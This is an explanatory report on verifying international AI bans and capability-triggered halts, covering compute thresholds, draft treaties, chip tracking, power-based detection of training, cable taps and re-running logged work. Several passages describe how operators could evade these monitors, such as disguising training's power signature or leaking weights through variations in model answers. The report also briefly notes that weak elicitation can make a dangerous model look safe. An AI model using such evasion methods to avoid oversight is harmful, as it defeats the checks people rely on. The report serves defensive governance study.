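# Verifying AI development bans and capability-triggered halts

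## What has to be proved under a ban, and what under a capability-triggered halt?

States that want to prevent dangerous artificial intelligence could write two kinds of agreement. A blanket ban forbids a class of AI development at all times, regardless of what any particular model can do. A capability-triggered halt allows development until a model shows a specified dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and then requires a stop. The trigger is the capability level together with the test for it. Researchers have published designs for both kinds of agreement since 2023, but no treaty of either kind is in force as of December 2026.

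A ban and a capability-triggered halt would both have to bind rivals, above all the United States and China, and each rival could gain by cheating while the other complied. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for a state only when it is confident enough that the other side is restrained too. Verification is meant to provide that confidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Verification is therefore a matter of degree, and it has to convince an adversary, who will give little weight to a government's own word or to a computer log that the same government could have edited.

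### Training runs, chips and FLOP

Most proposals rely on the physical process by which companies make AI models. A modern model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's predictions become good. A run usually has a long first stage, called pre-training, followed by post-training, in which the developer continues to train the same model to, for example, follow instructions or reason through hard problems. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though a service with millions of users can keep a great many machines busy.

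Developers do this work on specialised processors, AI chips, which they house by the thousand in data centres. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, and a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match it. The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A run's total is simple to estimate:

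total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years at peak speed, or a thousand of them under 12 days. Real systems run well below peak, so the actual times would be longer, perhaps double.

People who draft agreements favor training compute as a measure for two reasons. First, larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Second, the hardware comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Regulators can find and count chips, which they cannot do with ideas. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI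 Safety*, reviewed the proposals for international agreements that had appeared since 2023 and found that most set a threshold in training FLOP and regulate whatever exceeds it. They also note that scaling laws are observations about past models and may not hold for future ones, and that a FLOP threshold, as a proxy for capability, becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation.

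### A ban in treaty language

A detailed draft of a blanket ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods will most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. Its core provisions prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring.

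The article-by-article account in MIRI's *Summary* also includes a prohibition on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. This stricter limit makes sense because strong models already exist, and a developer who starts from one skips the compute-heavy first stage of training. A fairly modest amount of further training could then make the model more capable than any model trained from scratch under the main limit.

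Companies had already trained models well above these thresholds when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and neither was among the most capable models. By 2025 around 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The draft sets the thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and Scher and colleagues judge that a threshold set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. People could go on using existing models under the draft, so data centres would keep running, and inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

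Several other rules are meant to make the main one checkable. States would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chip production and oversee checks on how chips are used. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would submit a report with its code, data and estimated FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it on site. The Technical Body could then request intermediate copies of the model and pause the run if the findings alarmed it.

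The draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites, on faster or more efficient AI chips, and on methods that would sharply raise general capability or cut the computation needed to reach it. Without these restrictions, the FLOP limit would become ineffective over time, because developers could use better methods to train a dangerous model with less than 10^24 FLOP.

### A halt, first among companies and then among states

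The idea of a capability-triggered halt developed as a scheme for companies. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a five-step scheme for the handful of firms that train frontier models. First, someone runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests a frontier model for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping develop new biological weapons. Second, if the model fails, meaning it shows a dangerous ability, its developer pauses. Third, other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. Fourth, the firm that found the problem contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Fifth, work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are met.

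In this scheme, a developer that pauses stops training, fine-tuning and deploying the model that failed and similar models. It restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back publication of related research so that others cannot quickly reproduce the result. Alaga and Schuett lean, with less certainty, towards stopping the research too. They leave open how alike models must be to count as similar, but suggest architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria.

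The scheme differs from a general moratorium mainly in its trigger, which "Coordinated Pausing" does not specify. The paper argues for a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but also for one that misses no dangerous model, and it says that how to balance the two is an open question. This is a large gap. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent thought that companies should pause development on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is easy to agree on that when nobody has to say what counts as sufficient. The MIRI draft, by contrast, gives a number that a negotiator could dispute.

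Alaga and Schuett describe four increasingly binding versions of the scheme: pausing by choice under public pressure, a collective agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models under contract, and a legal duty. The voluntary version relies on goodwill alone, and they suggest whistleblower programmes and outside investigators as remedies. Those may be enough for firms under one legal system, with regulators and courts behind them, but they would not be enough between states, so a treaty has to provide substitutes for those institutions.

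Scholefield, Martin and Barten attempt this with a proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a compute threshold would require rigorous audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up, would run the system and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Poor security could presumably lead to a pause too, so the trigger is wider than a failed capability test. The drafters concede that evaluation is an immature science and quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

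### What each side would have to show

Suppose a company begins a general-purpose training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the run is a breach as soon as it starts, whatever the model turns out to be able to do, because it needs approval and is fifty times the largest size that can be approved. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the same run can be legal. It becomes a breach only if the company hides it, obstructs the auditors, or continues after an order to stop.

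Under a ban, the parties have to establish that nobody, anywhere, is doing the forbidden thing. Clean inspections can't fully prove this, because a single hidden data centre would make it false. The chip rules in the MIRI draft break the claim into more manageable ones. Inspectors check that the chips in declared facilities do no forbidden training, and separately that no large group of chips exists outside those facilities. The second check is still a search for something that may not exist, but its scope is limited. Few factories make these chips, so an inspector can in principle compare the number made with the number declared and focus on the difference. The draft's research clauses have no such limit, because ideas can't be counted as chips can.

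A halt requires the parties to establish that inspectors found every run the agreement covers, that each model was tested well enough, and that any developer whose model crossed the line has stopped. Each of these involves proving a negative. Showing that inspectors found every run means showing that no run escaped them, which is the same problem a ban poses. Passing a model means concluding that it lacks an ability, when the tester has seen only that the ability did not appear. Getting a model to show the most it can do, which evaluators call elicitation, takes skill and time, and a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Showing that a developer has stopped means showing that nobody is continuing to train the model, or a copy of it, somewhere else.

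Failures in such a chain compound. To use invented figures, inspectors might have a 90 per cent chance of finding a given dangerous run, the test a 90 per cent chance of then revealing the danger, and the stop a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all three succeed is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. Under a ban with a compute limit, inspectors can establish whether there has been a breach by finding the run and measuring its size, so they don't need the test.

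That arithmetic makes a ban look easier to verify than it is, because the chance of finding a run depends on how large a run inspectors are looking for. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors must catch any run above 10^24 FLOP, and unapproved runs from 10^22. A halt might examine only the largest models, such as those above 10^25, where the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, or 10^26, where President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times the chip-hours of a run of 10^24, so it is much harder to conceal. But a halt has this advantage only if its drafters set a high threshold. Most of the international proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues start regulating at lower levels, from 10^21 to 10^25.

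If other developers must pause work on similar models once a trigger goes off, as Alaga and Schuett propose, the parties have to show that every company has stopped a whole category of activity. They are then verifying a ban for as long as the pause lasts, and its scope depends on what counts as "similar".

### Bans on a quantity, an activity or a result

The evidence needed to verify a ban depends on what the ban forbids. A compute-based ban forbids training above a set number of FLOP, and inspectors check it by accounting for chips and their use. A ban on an activity, such as the MIRI draft's research restrictions, forbids a kind of work at any scale, and checking it depends much more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A ban on a result forbids the feared outcome itself, as Article I of the MIRI draft does by prohibiting any development of superintelligence. Inspectors could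 not check Article I directly, so the draft uses FLOP limits and research controls as measurable stand-ins.

An American bill of September 2026 instead defines the forbidden result by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar, would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

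Someone has to test a system to find out whether it has these properties, because counting chips won't reveal them, and the clause about easy modification means the testing must be rigorous. So although the text is a ban, enforcing this part of it would require the same evidence as a capability-triggered halt, with the precursor characteristics serving as triggers. As with a halt, a test can reveal a forbidden system only once that system, or something close to it, exists, so the bill has a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill also includes a blunter measure, a temporary pause on advanced AI development until that agency has its rules in place.

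A ban on superintelligence therefore needs either a proxy that inspectors can measure or a capability test. Using a proxy means searching for training runs and chips again, while using a test brings most of the burdens of verifying a halt.

Capability-triggered halts, like bans, rely on compute thresholds. Nobody can test every model to the standard a treaty would need, so drafters use training compute as what Scholefield and colleagues call an initial filter, and auditors examine only the models above the threshold. A dangerous model trained with less compute is therefore never tested. Some designers have tried to improve the filter by adding other measures, such as the number of weights, the quality of the training data or the capability that developers expect. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capability in its threshold, but admits that it is hard to predict and may be hard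 to enforce.

The filter also has to change as algorithms improve. One draft treaty would have states review it at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days before the American and Chinese members of its council must agree. If the filter falls behind the technology, the models permitted under a ban become more capable, and so do the models that go untested under a halt.

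Few proposals are purely a ban or purely a capability-triggered halt. The MIRI ban includes a limited halt, because its technical body can stop an approved run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if it finds cause for concern. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, included in the 2025 review, reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a single joint international laboratory and forbids all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference that matters for inspectors is whether a breach depends on the amount of computation or on what the model can do, and a single treaty can use both tests at different scales.

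### Where matters stand in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but does not choose between a ban and a halt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also committed his company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that he ranked possible agreements between rival governments by feasibility. He considered a ban on a few narrow and obviously dangerous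 uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pacing or pause. This ranks what governments might sign, which may not match what they could verify. The testing agreement would also fall short of a halt unless a failed test obliged somebody to stop.

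The Sanders bill, which would also make an international ban on superintelligence a goal of US policy, is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). At a September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two countries' leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military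 AI*). The reports on these summits describe no limit on training and no right for either country to inspect the other's data centres.

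## How can inspectors check that declared data centres run no banned training?

Inspectors would check a ban based on training compute by following the same steps at every site. The state declares its AI chips, inspectors count and tag them, and the owners move them into monitored buildings. Instruments, or the chips themselves, record what work the chips do, and inspectors compare the record with the operator's declaration.

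*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of this routine. The team, mostly from the American research institute RAND, interviewed 18 experts and sorted the possible checks into six layers, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power and heat. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

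At a declared data centre, inspectors have to use the technical layers to check that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and that it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. They need both checks because an operator could disguise a banned training run as permitted work, or describe its permitted work honestly and leave the training run out.

### Declaring, counting and moving the chips

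Baker and colleagues propose that owners declare their large clusters. They add that a registry of individual chips isn't strictly necessary but would make checking easier. States may find declarations tolerable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a data centre's location is much less useful to a rival than the models inside it.

Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed between visits. MIRI judges that states could start this almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to copy, and random checks to track chips from the factory to their destruction. These measures show that the chips are where the owner declared them, but not what the chips are computing.

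Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). But 1 per cent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which at peak speed could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in under 12 days. To have the same chance of detecting 100 missing chips from that list, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

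A chip could also help to prove its own location. Servers at several known places send it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and each server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. Real networks are slower than light, so the method gives only a rough location, but it needs no visit, which some states would count as an advantage. The method fails if the owner extracts the key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed ban, point out that owners could also decline to install the necessary software. Their draft begins with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips.

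The same draft would require all but the smallest clusters to move into monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and finds this requirement only in that draft. The argument for it is that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to cheat could combine clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres, and a few large sites are easier to watch than many small ones.

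### How training differs from inference

The MIRI draft permits inference on existing models, so inspectors can't treat a running chip as suspicious in itself and have to check what kind of work it is doing.

During inference, chips run a user's text through the model to produce the answer piece by piece, while the weights stay fixed. Training adds two operations. After each batch of text, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how every weight should change (the gradients), and then they change the weights (the optimiser update). When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together, slow down while they exchange gradients, and repeat this cycle roughly once a second.

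Training and inference have different outward signs. A site's power use rises and falls regularly during training, whereas a chatbot service's power use fluctuates with the number of requests. Training moves huge amounts of data between chips but sends very little out of the building, while inference sends out a steady stream of answers.

An operator could blur any of these differences, for instance by mixing training with inference, slowing the training down or making its rhythm irregular. Whether this is practical depends largely on how much efficiency the operator loses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, may need little disguise, because much of its computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. The power experiments of 2026 covered ordinary training and fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.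 Evidence is therefore weakest for a kind of training that would count towards the MIRI draft's stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which requires the most precise measurement.

### Reading the power supply

The best direct evidence that power measurements can reveal training comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around a power cable for one Nvidia H200 AI chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered seventeen openly available models, in training and in inference, and 25 other conditions such as non-AI programs and an idle chip. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which causes a brief, deep dip in power.

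Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The researchers used an external probe because the operator's software controls the chip's own power readings and could replay old ones.

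A classifier trained on known ways of disguising training may still miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative proposed by Scher and Thiergart, in which a monitor is calibrated on permitted work running on the operator's own chips and raises an alarm when anything departs from it. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 for 23.4 hours. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

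The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on hardware that the operator controls. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, and they will notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves, but in one of Kimpson's corrupted set-ups the monitor passed that test and still missed disguised training. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to it.

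A larger difficulty is scaling the method from one chip to a data centre. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is little evidence for a rate, but if that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could not investigate each one, so they would have to look for alarms that go off together across many chips, which a large training run should produce and random errors should not.

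Alternatively, inspectors could put one meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's power use and searched it for the one-second cycle that training produces, tracking the cycle as it sped up or slowed down. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the operator wasn't trying to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in a five-minute window, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows.

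Of eight general ways to hide training's beat, only one worked well, and its strongest form concealed training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. But real runs last for days or months, and over a single day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms on about one innocent day in a thousand. In small training experiments, this kind of disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

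These results come from simulated power traces, and other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues still detected training when it made up as little as a fifth of the AI power use. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a fifth is 20,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours at peak speed. A run on 1 per cent of the chips would reach the same total in under 12 days, with a beat twenty times weaker. A meter on the building would therefore work much better for a ban with a high threshold than for the MIRI draft, unless inspectors also put meters on individual racks.

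### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical, which would reduce the need to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips can hinder training while still allowing text generation, because text takes up so little space. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at three bytes per token, 128 chips send out less than a megabyte a second. To train one model across many such groups, the chips have to exchange gradients, which come to 200 gigabytes per update for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. Over a connection sized for text, one update would take about three days. Scher and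 Thiergart think operators could apply such limits with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the operator's code.

New distributed training methods that need less communication will weaken this limit. The limit also does not restrict training inside a single group. At peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so a group of that size could break the MIRI draft's main rule without sending any gradients outside. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take it about 25 years. Smaller groups would help, though they would probably serve the largest models less efficiently.

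MIRI suggests going further, with chips that can run models but cannot train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for pre-training, but a determined state might still use them for it, so a treaty would need chips deliberately designed to prevent training.

### Records made by chips and by taps on the cables

Power measurements can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they don't identify the model or the data. The chip could record both itself. Many recent AI chips have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing the data to one another. Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot could make a chip issue a signed certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which result.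 If the operator could not suppress or forge any certificates, inspectors would have a complete history of the jobs run at the site.

Inspectors can't rely on today's chips to do this against a hostile government. Researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features, and Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020 with a laptop. Under a treaty, the operator would possess the chips and have ample time to attack them, and one party might distrust the company that designed or made them. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so certified chips are a plan for future generations of hardware.

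Network taps would avoid this problem by recording the data that travels between chips, on separate devices that both sides have examined. With enough of that traffic, inspectors could check whether a cluster did only the work its operator declared. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment beside the chips, including some in the same package as the chips. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys.

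A more modest design taps only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the traffic itself. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer checks it against the declared work. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

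The gateway also rewrites unused parts of each message and releases messages on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide information in those parts or in the timing. Devices that split the light in the optical fibre give each side a copy of the signal, so neither has to trust the other's processor.

This design is meant to make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building, but it would not stop the run itself. An operator could still smuggle information out by hiding it in tiny variations in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Operators could prevent most of this leakage by making inference exactly repeatable, so that the same question always produces an identical answer. In 2026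 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this with little loss of speed, according to its developers.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have simulated part of the design in software but have not yet built the hardware.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check whether the operator's log describes work that actually took place by repeating randomly chosen entries. For inference, they rerun a sample of past requests on the declared model and compare the answers. For an approved training run, they use checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals. They start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on the declared data, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Most of the re-running would have to happen on computers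 that both sides trust, because the operator could rig its own machines to fake a match.

Rerunning a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of operations, and small differences build up. Inspectors can accept results within a margin, which leaves some room for cheating, or require operators to log enough detail that an identical machine would reproduce the result exactly. Baker and colleagues believe the second option adds little overhead for inference.

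A dishonest operator might also fabricate a record that passes the test by choosing data or starting weights that lead to a result it already has. Baker and colleagues collect ways to prevent this. Both sides can help choose the random starting weights and the order of the training data, which defeats any scheme that relies on carefully arranged data. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly saw last, since models tend to memorise recent data. These defences have had only limited experimental testing, and the random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

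Re-running logged jobs can confirm the entries in a log, but it can't reveal a job that the operator left out. Inspectors have to compare the log with the site's total capacity to find omitted jobs.

### When the computation does not add up

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in a period, subtract the work they have verified, and try to account for the rest. Baker and colleagues list three signs of a hidden job: the declared work seems to run more slowly than it should, the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match that work.

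The estimate is difficult because a chip can be busy without doing much useful work. Useful work can range from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. An operator hiding a training run has an incentive to exaggerate how much computation its declared work needs, and could add pointless calculations to the declared code to support the claim. Inspectors could search the code for such padding, but Baker and colleagues consider this one of the harder problems.

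Small accounting errors matter a great deal when the compute threshold is low. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of that, the unverified 5 per cent is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run. At the same rate, unverified compute would take more than six years to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

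Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to catch the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, not to make such fine distinctions. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at peak, and even at half speed this is several times the MIRI draft's limit. Baker and colleagues also warn that off-chip methods suit only situations where fairly large errors are acceptable. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and argue that a lower threshold doesn't in itself weaken the control of declared chips, since inspectors monitor each chip individually. That would be true if every chip produced perfect certificates. But with power sensors and partial logs, the margin of error grows with the size of the site, and a lower treaty limit doesn't reduce it.

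### Where the main studies disagree

Scher and Thiergart ask how to show that a data centre isn't carrying out a large training run at all. Baker and colleagues want to verify almost any rule about models, data and code, including rules that permit large training runs under certain conditions. They therefore treat classifying work as training or inference as only a supplement, because it is too coarse to settle whether a particular training run is legal. Under a ban defined by the amount of compute used, that classification gives inspectors much of the information they need, so the power experiments are more useful for verifying a ban than Baker and colleagues suggest.

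Scher and Thiergart also differ from Baker and colleagues on timing. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods need years of research, but that engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device is a secure processor, attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-sensing case, which could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Baker and colleagues discuss this family of devices, known as FlexHEGs, alongside network taps, and stress that the strongest versions need new hardware. Both may be right about different versions. Until the engineering is done, Scher and Thiergart would use physical access instead, while Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers and interviews, which governments could organise sooner.

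The third large study is *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Ben Harack and colleagues published in July 2025 at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes "digital perimeters" that record commitments to all of a cluster's traffic, the idea that Cankaya and colleagues developed into a hardware design. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the study also includes limits on connections between chips, approval before training, and offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a current permit. It relies on cryptographic proofs of training. Both of the other studies include re-running declared workloads, but according to the comparison this one does not.

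The comparison is rough. For example, it leaves offline licensing out of the measures in the "six layers" study, although Baker and colleagues do discuss it. Their doubts about it are political, because a permit system that can detect a violation can also switch off a rival's chips. They would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown. Scher and Thiergart include remote kill switches among their options. States would probably argue more about the power to disable a country's data centres than about the engineering, since that power could be used as a weapon.

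### What operators would have to give up

Cameras and chip counts reveal a site's size and layout. Checking a log of the work done there is far more sensitive, because inspectors may need the model's weights, its training code and samples of users' conversations. Baker and colleagues propose keeping all of this inside equipment that outputs only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", but computers that all parties trust do not yet exist to the necessary standard. Companies would also have to store customers' requests for later checks, and customers might object.

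Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used power and electromagnetic signals to recover a model's structure and weights and to reconstruct users' text. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the slowest sensor that still works. The classifier in Gargiulo and Kulp's study lost little accuracy after a 256-fold cut in the sampling rate. A building-level meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less than a fast probe on every chip. But a coarser sensor also misses smaller violations.

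A device from a rival state might contain a hidden transmitter or a way to damage the site. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, published designs that are the same for all parties, dismantling some devices at random, and keeping the devices off the internet. To get small margins of error, operators might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes like theirs would also require inspectors on site continuously.

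Under the MIRI draft, the operator must switch off a group of chips, and inspectors must make sure they stay off, if the operator refuses these conditions or no method can establish what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort, because the operator of a consolidated site can cut the power to every chip from a single point. A shutdown would also end the site's permitted inference and the income from it.

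## Can chips and training runs be hidden from inspectors?

Meters, network taps and re-run samples work at declared sites, but a state that intended to cheat could leave some chips off its declaration and train on those.

Undeclared compute is the main way a ban based on compute limits could fail. It also defeats a capability-triggered halt, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. A state could submit its declared models for testing, see them pass, and train a more dangerous one in secret.

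Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to break down as compute limits fall, because smaller training runs fit into smaller buildings. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on declared sites.

### Tracing chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of trying to find secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect, distributed training could let many sites train a model together, and chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

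Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a monitored building. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to hold for now, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too big and complex to build. If it does, inspectors need to search only for chips that left the factory before the treaty began. That stock is already about 20 million H100-equivalents and is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

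### What is left over after the count

Reconciliation means comparing the number of chips made with the number that owners declare. The best public attempt is Epoch AI's database of chip owners, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate how many chips would be unaccounted for under a treaty. Of 20.2 million chips, the database traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for.

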